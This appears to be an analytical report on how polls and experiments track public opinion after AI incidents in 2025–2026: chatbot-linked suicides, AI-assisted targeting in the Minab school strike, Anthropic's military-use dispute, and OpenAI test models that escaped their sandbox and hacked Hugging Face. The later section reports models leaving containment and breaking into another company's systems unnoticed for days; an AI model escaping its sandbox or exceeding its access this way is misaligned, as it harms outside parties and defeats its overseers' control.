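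It is undisputed that the two boys died and that both had talked at length with a chatbot. The families allege that the chatbots worsened the boys' distress and that the companies could have foreseen it. OpenAI denies responsibility. A settlement ends a case without a verdict, so it leaves the question of cause open, and a trial might not have answered it either. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that clinicians who have studied suicide for decades often cannot predict it even in their own patients, which is a reason to doubt anyone who confidently names a single cause.

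### Whether chatbots help or hurt

In June 2026, twenty months after Garcia sued, Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. The question mentioned neither suicide nor any particular case. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report that 39 percent thought chatbots did more to hurt lonely people and 19 percent thought they did more to help. For depression the figures were 36 and 17 percent, and for stress 29 and 22. Across the three questions, between 27 and 33 percent were not sure.

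Adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to say chatbots hurt lonely people (49 percent compared with 32 percent), largely because fewer of them were unsure (15 percent compared with 40 percent). Among people who chose either "help" or "hurt", the older group was more negative. On depression, 80 percent of older people who took a side said chatbots hurt, compared with 64 percent of younger people who did. Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, so they may have had more reason to form a view, favorable or not.

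Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more negative views, though it asked about AI in general over the next ten years. In February and March 2026, 48 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on mental health and 17 percent a positive one. In June and July, 61 percent expected a negative effect on children's safety online and 11 percent a positive one. Of the thirteen areas in the two surveys, only privacy had a worse balance of expectations than children's safety. Annenberg asked about mental health and children's safety only once each, so there are no earlier figures to show whether the lawsuits contributed to these views.

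Canadian data also suggest that the most publicized harm is not necessarily the one that worries people most. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,454 people in late 2025 about young people's use of chatbots. Of the seven risks in the survey, misinformation concerned the most respondents (81 percent), and encouragement of risky behavior, including self-harm, concerned the fewest (73 percent). Self-harm would probably rank higher if people judged risks mainly by how easily a shocking example came to mind. However, the gap is only eight points, and a large majority was concerned about each risk.

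### Polls on lawsuits and rules

Agreement is much higher when pollsters ask what the law should do. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports the highest figure. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, polled 2,000 voting-age Americans with YouGov after the Raine lawsuit became news. The magazine The Argument asked voters a broader question about bad advice from chatbots and reported the answers in *We need to be able to sue AI companies*.

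DOAR (2026), a trial consulting firm, surveyed people eligible to serve on juries. Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* describes the results of a March 2026 poll in which Rutgers University researchers asked New Jersey adults about rules for chatbots that receive questions about mental health.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | In favor |
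|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | 2,000 voting-age Americans | Families' right to sue if an AI product contributed to harms, including suicide, in their child | 90% |
| The Argument | American voters | Companies' legal liability when following a chatbot's advice has harmful results | 79% |
| DOAR | 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service | Companies' responsibility when a chatbot plays a role in a suicide | Two-thirds |
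| Rutgers Health | 1,568 New Jersey adults | Regulating how chatbots interact with people who want mental health advice | Nearly 60% |

Wording could explain the 11-point gap between the first two polls. A voter who reads about "harmful outcomes" may think of a bad investment. The Institute for Family Studies listed harms "such as suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis, or addiction in their child", which gives respondents severe examples before they answer. This would be the availability heuristic again, with the examples coming from the questionnaire instead of the news.

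Two other results make this explanation less convincing. DOAR's question was about suicide and nothing else, and it got less agreement than The Argument's. The Institute for Family Studies also asked whether AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do. That question didn't mention suicide, and 90 percent agreed with it too. (It came last, after two questions that did mention suicide, so some respondents may still have had the subject in mind.)

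Other features of the 90 percent question probably matter at least as much. It was about a child, while DOAR's was about suicides in general. It was about a right to sue, which a person can support without knowing whether the company was at fault. It also offered four degrees of agreement and disagreement, and only 2 of the 2,000 respondents gave no opinion. In Pew's survey, which offered "not sure", about 30 percent chose it. The Canadian survey let people choose among several parties, and a smaller majority, 56 percent, held AI companies primarily responsible when young people come to harm, while 12 percent chose parents, 9 percent the young people themselves and 8 percent government.

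A pollster could easily run a proper test by giving half the sample a question that mentions suicide and the other half the same question without it. With 1,000 people in each half, a gap of about three points would be enough to rule out chance, so a poll the size of the Institute for Family Studies' would easily detect an 11-point effect. No pollster appears to have done this for chatbot deaths. These four polls also have no earlier reading, so they can't show that support rose after the deaths.

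Two of the polls linked AI use to opposite attitudes. Among New Jersey adults who had used AI on mental health topics, nearly three-fourths supported regulation, well above the share of all adults. DOAR found that people who regularly use AI or know it well were less likely to hold companies responsible for a suicide. These results are compatible, partly because the groups differ. DOAR's regular users include people who only draft emails with a chatbot, while the New Jersey group had asked one about something painful, and some may have received a poor answer. A person can also excuse a company for a past death and still want rules for future conversations. Age may partly explain DOAR's result, since its older respondents assigned more blame and older people use AI less. That result fits the normalization account better than the New Jersey result does, but people chose whether to use AI, so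 neither result shows that using it changed anyone's opinion.

### The laws that followed

Legislators have reacted more visibly than the public. JCOTS counts about 100 chatbot bills introduced in more than 30 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. The same report also gives 16 as the number of states with new chatbot laws, so both figures are right only if each of those states passed exactly one. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors.

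The new laws match Birkland's account of focusing events, because they passed while general concern stayed flat. They focus on children partly for a legal reason. A White House executive order had discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of it. The record fits less well with Hayes's idea that consensus makes an issue less newsworthy and so slows its momentum. Chatbot bills became law even though voters in both parties favored a right to sue, with support from 95 percent of Harris voters and 88 percent of Trump voters in the Institute for Family Studies' poll.

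### Whether a few deaths distort policy

Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh, a law student, object in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that legislators are responding to a few tragedies and ignoring the many more people whom chatbots help. They estimate that more than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, often because of stigma, harm to their careers or fear that someone will intervene against their will. A chatbot is always available and does not judge them. In one study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 92 percent of those found the advice helpful.

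Miers and Yeh expect that if the law makes companies liable for any conversation that someone later links to a death, companies will end conversations or recite a crisis line at the first sign of distress. Some people respond to that with shame or stop talking. They argue that companies would also have less reason to invest in better detection of suicidal thoughts, since every attempt to improve it would bring legal risk. Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider shielding companies from some liability instead.

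Many of the safeguards that Miers and Yeh worry about are popular. More than three-quarters of DOAR's respondents supported measures such as giving hotline information or passing worrying conversations to human reviewers. It's unclear how many had considered that a lonely teenager might tell a chatbot less if a stranger could read the conversation. A poll that described this drawback before asking for an opinion would better measure what people want.

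The number of known deaths can't settle the argument, because it is almost no help in measuring the rate of harm. That rate is the number of deaths chatbots caused, divided by the number of people who used them in a comparable way. The only sources for the first number are lawsuits and news stories, which include some deaths that chatbots may not have caused and miss others that no family connected to a chatbot. JCOTS notes that no incident reporting system exists to fill the gap. Estimates of the second number vary widely. Pew found that 14 percent of American adults, or about 37 million people, use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* describes a Stanford survey of 2,000 adults in which 24 percent had used language models for mental health purposes, which would be about 64 million people nationally.

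With use this common, many people who die by suicide will have talked to a chatbot whether or not it did them any harm. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If the 24 percent who have used a chatbot for mental health died at the same rate as everyone else, the calculation would be

0.24 × 49,000 ≈ 12,000 deaths a year

among people who had used a chatbot this way, even if chatbots had no effect at all. The real number is probably higher, because people who look for such support are in more distress than average. A few dozen known cases are therefore compatible with chatbots causing deaths, preventing them or making no difference on balance. But the same arithmetic is no reassurance. If chatbots raised the risk in this group by just one percent, they would cause about 120 deaths a year, which would be far more than the five deaths in the lawsuits of late 2025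 and too few to notice in national statistics.

The 30 Replika users who said the chatbot helped them avoid suicide also had no comparison group, and people who died could not answer the survey.

JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence of population-level harm but still recommends legislation, arguing that waiting is also a policy choice. With social media, companies' voluntary commitments mostly failed, scientific evidence came too late to be useful, and a lack of public data delayed action further. JCOTS therefore proposes laws that target design features rather than topics of conversation, require companies to disclose what they know, and are reviewed after they take effect. The Argument supports liability on the grounds that it would make companies work hard to prevent harmful advice. But the article would not impose liability for all medical advice, since a chatbot that tells someone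 to go to the emergency room can save a life.

The two sides disagree mostly about how companies will behave, and the new state laws should provide evidence. If Miers and Yeh are right, chatbots in the 16 states should come to end difficult conversations sooner than chatbots elsewhere, unless companies apply the strictest state's rules nationwide. Disclosure requirements like those JCOTS recommends would also make it possible to estimate a rate.

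### AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, using Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform. Accounts differ on how much the AI did. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's AI model Claude worked inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

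On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), estimates of children killed start at about 120, and a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building had been inside the compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

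Reporters have described several human failures. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. Sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by then.

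Headlines have sometimes been simpler than the findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, names only AI in its headline, but the causes it attributes to Bloomberg include flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. In the terms of Kasperson and colleagues, the newsletter was a station that amplified one part of the signal. US Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This institutional endorsement of AI after a vivid incident implies that officials think there was too little AI checking, or at least not too much.

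### Polls on military AI before and after February 28

Gallup polling from before the war provides a baseline. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that in a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* adds that support rose to 53 percent when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had built such weapons first. A war could therefore move opinion both ways, since a bombed school is a reason to oppose military AI and an armed enemy is a reason to support it.

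The other baseline is from February 25, 2026, three days before the first strikes. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. Twenty-one percent wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent favored researching them without deploying them.

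Morning Consult asked about the subject again on March 6–8, a week into the war, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 percent of 2,200 adults agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The drop from 79 to 75 percent is larger than the margin of error, but it doesn't show that the war made Americans less attached to human control, because the earlier question was about who makes the final decision and ARI's was about whether humans take part at all. ARI also asked in two slightly different ways whether a human operator should have to approve the use of lethal force. Each time 73 percent said yes, which suggests that respondents had settled views on that question.

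In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Gallup's figures from the year before were very close, but Gallup had asked about developing weapons. Support was 56 percent among Republicans and 20 percent among Democrats, a far wider gap than ITIF had found on human control. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since a Republican can want AI to select targets and a human to approve them. Before the war with Iran, the parties already differed by 19 points on ITIF's question about deploying AI-controlled weapons. By March, though, the Trump administration was using AI to select targets in a war that Democrats opposed. In a later poll, AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting*, 61 percent of Republicans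 and 10 percent of Democrats thought the war had been worth fighting.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic give the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then told agencies to stop using Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's stance against military use of AI underscores growing skepticism*, Trump was approving the attack on Iran around the time he announced that the Pentagon would phase out Anthropic's technology.

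Pollsters asked about this dispute in at least four ways. In each, only a minority supported forcing companies to comply, though the size of that minority depended on the other answers offered. When ITIF offered two answers, 53 percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, and 29 percent said companies should have to give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), which surveyed 1,541 registered voters on March 8–12, added a compromise option. In that survey, 42 percent chose the company's right to decide, 23 percent chose compromise, and 17 percent chose the military's right to use the technology. In ARI's poll, 41 percent wanted the government to negotiate limits with a company that refused, 16 percent would ban it from doing business in the country, and 12 percent would compel it to comply.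 Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a Data for Progress poll in which 53 percent opposed compelling unrestricted access.

Party differences depended even more on the wording. On ITIF's question, 58 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans sided with the companies' right to restrict use, a gap of 15 points. Change Research also described the dispute, but asked voters whether they sided with Anthropic or with Hegseth. On that question, 78 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans chose Anthropic, a gap of 64 points. News in the two weeks between the polls may explain some of the increase, but the mention of Hegseth is a clear source cue. ITIF had found that 56 percent of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so for many respondents the defense secretary's name was probably the most useful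 information in the question.

Anthropic drew more support across party lines when a question didn't mention Hegseth. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that Anthropic had refused the military and lost its place to OpenAI, then asked them to describe their thoughts on AI in war in their own words. Respondents from both parties praised Anthropic's refusal. Some consumers also downloaded Claude to support the company, and that week it overtook ChatGPT in American phone app downloads for the first time (Newsday, 2026), but these consumers are not a representative sample of the public.

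### Why the war's effect is unknown

None of these polls isolates the effect of the war on opinion about AI. The Anthropic dispute was already in the news when ITIF's poll ran on February 25, and it came to a head the day before the first strikes, so even identical questions asked before and after the war began would have measured the effects of both. Nobody appears to have asked such questions. Gallup surveyed Americans about AI again in June 2026, but the results highlighted in its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) are about use, trust and job training, not weapons. CISSM's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026), a University of Maryland review of polls on the war from March and April, lists questions about negotiation, escalation, the Strait of Hormuz, nuclear issues and Israel, but none about AI.

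Annenberg's survey happens to come closest to a usable test. Its first wave ran from February 17 to March 20, so some people answered before the war began and some after. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in the summer. Their view of AI's effect on the country had become 1.4 points less negative on average, which is well within the margin of error. A researcher with the date of each interview could also compare early and late respondents within the first wave. But if half the sample answered before the war began, the margin of error for the difference would be about seven points, and Annenberg did not ask about military AI. The comparison could therefore detect little except a large effect of the war on views of AI in general.

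### The two kinds of incident compared

The chatbot deaths and the Minab strike differ most obviously in their victims. Setzer and Raine are known by name and photograph, their parents testified in Washington, and many American parents can imagine their own child in the same position. More than 120 children died in Minab, but they lived in a country at war with the United States, and few Americans could name one of them. When Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, more than 120 days after it happened, the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

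In the chatbot cases, transcripts record what the AI produced, but people disagree about whether it led to the death. Nobody doubts that missiles killed the children in Minab, and the dispute is over what the AI contributed. Kasperson and colleagues would expect both to cause alarm, since the people responsible for the systems do not seem to have a full account of what went wrong in either case. But a parent can see the AI's part in a chatbot case by reading the transcript. A reader has to follow an argument about databases and verification to see its part in Minab, and can easily conclude that the generals or the president were at fault.

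The partisan divide was wider on AI in war than on chatbot harm. Trump and Harris voters were seven points apart in their support for a right to sue over chatbot harm, while the parties were 36 points apart on AI target selection. Most of the politicians who asked about AI's role in Minab were Democrats. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on March 12 to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, a few days after 46 Senate Democrats had demanded an explanation of the strike. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers when ITIF asked about the principle of human control, but it asked before the war and without mentioning any official. Pollsters could find out whether that agreement survived the war by repeating the question word for word.

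## Opinion before and after an AI system broke into another company

People could reasonably disagree about how much the AI had contributed to the harm in the chatbot cases and the Minab strike. In July 2026, however, an AI company itself announced that its models had caused harm without being told to. The incident injured nobody, so it only borderline counts as vivid, but it bears more directly on catastrophic risk than the deaths in the other cases do.

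### What OpenAI disclosed

On July 21, OpenAI announced that models in an internal test had left their sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the test measured hacking ability, and the models broke in to get the solution. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion a week earlier without knowing whose model was responsible. The models stole no customer data, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an AI-generated entry in a public register of AI incidents.

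AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for an accident that does limited damage but reveals the possibility of a much worse one. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, described the break-in as the kind of warning shot that safety advocates had long worried about. The models acted without direction from OpenAI's staff, who did not know what the models had done for several days. Until then, the evidence that people could lose control of AI had come mostly from experiments and from escapes with no outside victim. A day earlier, OpenAI had described another unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

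In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the break-in had high signal value because the company that built the models had lost track of them. OpenAI strengthened the signal by predicting that such attacks would become more common, as Rowe reported in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (2026). Specialists had less to learn from the break-in because, according to Barry's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), expert assessments and hacking tests had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Some observers also doubted OpenAI's motives, and Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a divided reaction to the announcement.

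### Expected harm in daily life

Quinnipiac University asked Americans the same question before and after the break-in. In March 2026, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. In September, the figures were 53 and 34 percent, which the pollsters called "little changed". If the September sample was about as large as the one in March, the margin of error for the change in the share expecting more harm is 4.7 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, which rules out a large increase.

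In the year before the break-in, the share of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent. Over the same period, the share without an opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose by ten points. Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026. The results may differ because Quinnipiac's question offers no middle answer, so shifts among people with mixed feelings show up in its figures.

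If the break-in mostly raised fears about losing control of AI, though, the daily-life question would probably have missed the change. Someone can be horrified that OpenAI lost control of a model and still expect AI to be useful at work. The two kinds of worry diverged in Quinnipiac's March poll. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50 percent were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was no more likely to expect harm in daily life (54 percent compared with 61 percent, a difference within the margin of error for groups this small).

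### Fear for human survival

Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Quinnipiac appears to have asked this for the first time. The March questionnaire contains no such question, the April 2025 release mentions none, and the September release gives no earlier figure, although it compares the daily-life result with March. The closest question in March was about concern over AI in general, so its result, 80 percent concerned, can't serve as a baseline.

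Other pollsters had asked about human survival before July. The technology site Android Central reported American figures, apparently from late 2025, and YouGov asked people in Britain in December 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of American voters for The Argument that ended seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. In September, the polling firm Public First asked Americans a similar question for Politico, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

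| Source | Interviews | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Central | Late 2025 | Americans | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | Dec. 2025 | 1,287 British adults | Concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% |
| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 American registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
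| The Express Tribune | Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 American adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Sept. 2026 | American adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The two American polls from before the break-in asked nearly the same question but got 53 and 27 percent. That gap is larger than any effect one could reasonably expect from the break-in, so comparing different pollsters' figures from before and after July can't show whether the break-in changed opinion. YouGov's British question is the closest in wording to Quinnipiac's, and it got almost the same result seven months before the break-in. Britons are not Americans, but their answers suggest that a figure in the seventies can occur without such an incident, since it is easy to say yes when asked whether AI "could" threaten humanity.

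CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Most also want AI development to slow down but not stop. A single poll two months after the incident can't show whether the worry is new. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between two dangers after the widely reported incident, and 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The share more concerned about agents may still have grown, but nobody had asked the question in the spring.

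### Engagious's dial tests

The most direct evidence about the incident itself comes from focus groups. Engagious, an opinion research firm, ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, showing researchers which passages appeal to them or put them off. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes its attempt to build a case for safety rules that would persuade all four groups.

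The script started with problems people already recognized, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children. It then introduced catastrophic risk and ended with six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. In July, the script argued for taking catastrophic risk seriously by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face, and reports that it had a sizable persuasive effect on both groups. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Some compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

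The reaction fits Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge unique events, since the break-in resembled the start of a story participants already knew from films. Believing that the break-in had happened also required less trust in AI executives than believing a forecast would. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. One of those companies had admitted to the break-in, but Hugging Face had reported it first.

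Concern about catastrophe may matter less for policy support than Engagious expected. In July, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in the abstract, and some liberals doubted that government could enforce the rules competently.

These results are weak evidence of how much the incident changes minds. Engagious's summary gives no scores or number of participants. Focus groups usually have about eight to ten members, so each round may have included about 20 conservatives. With two random samples of 20, the margin of error for a difference in percentages is about 31 points, and people in a focus group also influence one another. Groups this small would not reveal a modest real effect, and a large apparent effect could be due to chance.

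Engagious also had no control group. If it had played the July script to another set of participants in August, it could have separated the effect of the new story from that of three weeks of news. It also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly in July, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. This new claim could have made participants more receptive before they heard about Hugging Face. The script also began to acknowledge that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have made some people less likely to dismiss them and may also explain some of the references to films. Since the project's purpose was to find a message that works, a researcher would have had little reason to look for other causes of the improvement.

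The July round took place a week after OpenAI's announcement, so it doesn't measure opinion before the incident either. What changed between the rounds was that Engagious told people about the break-in, so the comparison at most measures the effect of hearing the story in a sympathetic script. Experiments that randomly assign who hears a story avoid most of these problems, and researchers have run them with other stories about harm from AI.

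### The September warnings

Even if Americans did become more worried between July and the end of September, that month's public warnings about AI are a strong alternative explanation to the break-in. On September 10, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic insiders had just warned publicly that AI could end humanity this decade. Amodei, Altman and Musk also called for a slowdown in September. The Politico, CBS and Quinnipiac results all came out after the Anthropic warnings. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings in the context of a week of warnings about AI risk, not the hack.

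Many people seem to have taken the warnings seriously. The Express Tribune reports that in the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. People can evidently distrust executives in general and still think they are sincere about this risk.

Engagious's results suggest a way to separate the effect of the break-in from that of the executives' warnings. If the break-in persuades both sides and the warnings persuade mainly liberals, a rise driven by the warnings should be concentrated among Democrats. Most of the increase in Navigator's polls on regulation came from Democrats, which roughly fits that pattern. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

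I would not put much weight on this test, because Trump's dismissal of the warnings would have limited Republicans' concern whatever had alarmed everyone else. The two causes also overlap. Executives' warnings are easier to believe after a break-in, and the warnings gave journalists a reason to return to the break-in. On September 16, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the hack.

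### Whether people knew

There are two simple explanations for why the break-in left so little trace in the repeated polls. Few people may have heard of it, or hearing of it may change few minds. The effect on a national figure depends on both:

change in the national figure = share who heard × share of those who changed their answer

If 30 percent of adults had heard of the break-in and one in ten of them went from expecting more good than harm to expecting more harm, the national share expecting more harm would rise by three points, too little for Quinnipiac to detect. About one in six of those who had heard would have had to change their answer to move the result by more than the 4.7-point margin. We would therefore expect a flat result if hardly anyone had heard of the break-in, but also if many had and a sizable minority of them changed their minds.

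No pollster appears to have asked a national sample whether they had heard of the incident. The best evidence available is Engagious's remark that most participants had not, and it comes from a few dozen people at most. All of them were conservatives or liberals. People without a clear ideology tend to follow the news less, so awareness in the whole population may have been lower still.

Indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. A Caltech survey of registered voters found that 74 percent had heard of OpenAI, compared with at least 92 percent for companies such as Google and Amazon. About a quarter of voters therefore could not have recognized the company at fault, and Hugging Face is far more obscure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, tested voters on what AI can already do. Only 24 percent answered at least 12 of 16 questions correctly, and voters knew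 less about some of AI's negative abilities.

More people had probably heard of the hack by the time Quinnipiac interviewed people in September than in mid-August, when Engagious found that most of its focus group participants were unaware of it. In CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), published on August 2, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, calls the hack "very weird and unprecedented". CBS News was still covering it on August 31, in the morning television segment *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026).

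Low awareness is the better supported explanation, since people who first heard the story in Engagious's groups reacted strongly. But their reactions may have faded within days, and Engagious did not contact its participants again. People who had already heard of the break-in may also have been the least likely to change their minds, because those who follow AI news closely have mostly formed an opinion.

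The Annenberg Public Policy Center could help settle this by re-interviewing the people it surveyed in the summer. Those interviews ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, though Hugging Face's own first report came out at about the same time. Annenberg could ask people whether they had heard of the break-in, then compare how much answers had changed since the summer among those who had and those who had not. It would need to ask about the executives' warnings separately, because most people who know about one probably know about the other.

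## Experiments in which people read about harm from AI

Polls taken before and after an incident can't show what people would have thought if it had never happened. Experiments can measure the effect of something smaller, such as a news story. Researchers randomly assign people to read a text about harm from AI, a different text or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, earlier worry about AI and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The groups also live through the same events. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. Engagious's dial tests had no such comparison group.

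Researchers use different scales, so they often report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If a warning raises worry by 0.4 SD, the average person who read it is more worried than about two-thirds of the people who didn't. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.8 SD large.

### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

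Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If they are right, the executives' warnings of September 2026 could have made people less worried about chatbots and children. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in three experiments on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which Jones also uses. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

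Participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

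After reading headlines about catastrophe, people rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are a little over 0.2 SD if answers varied about as much as they usually do on such scales. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase might be due to chance once the researchers correct for the number of tests. The correction matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests of effects that did not exist would still produce three or four apparent findings.

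Worry about present harms did not fall in any consistent way. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The one result that favors the critics came from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of a random selection, found an increase of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. All groups rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

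Participants can rate both kinds of risk higher, but the risks compete for limited space in newspapers and time in legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weaken the idea that extinction stories distract individuals, but leave open whether such stories affect research funding and regulators' priorities.

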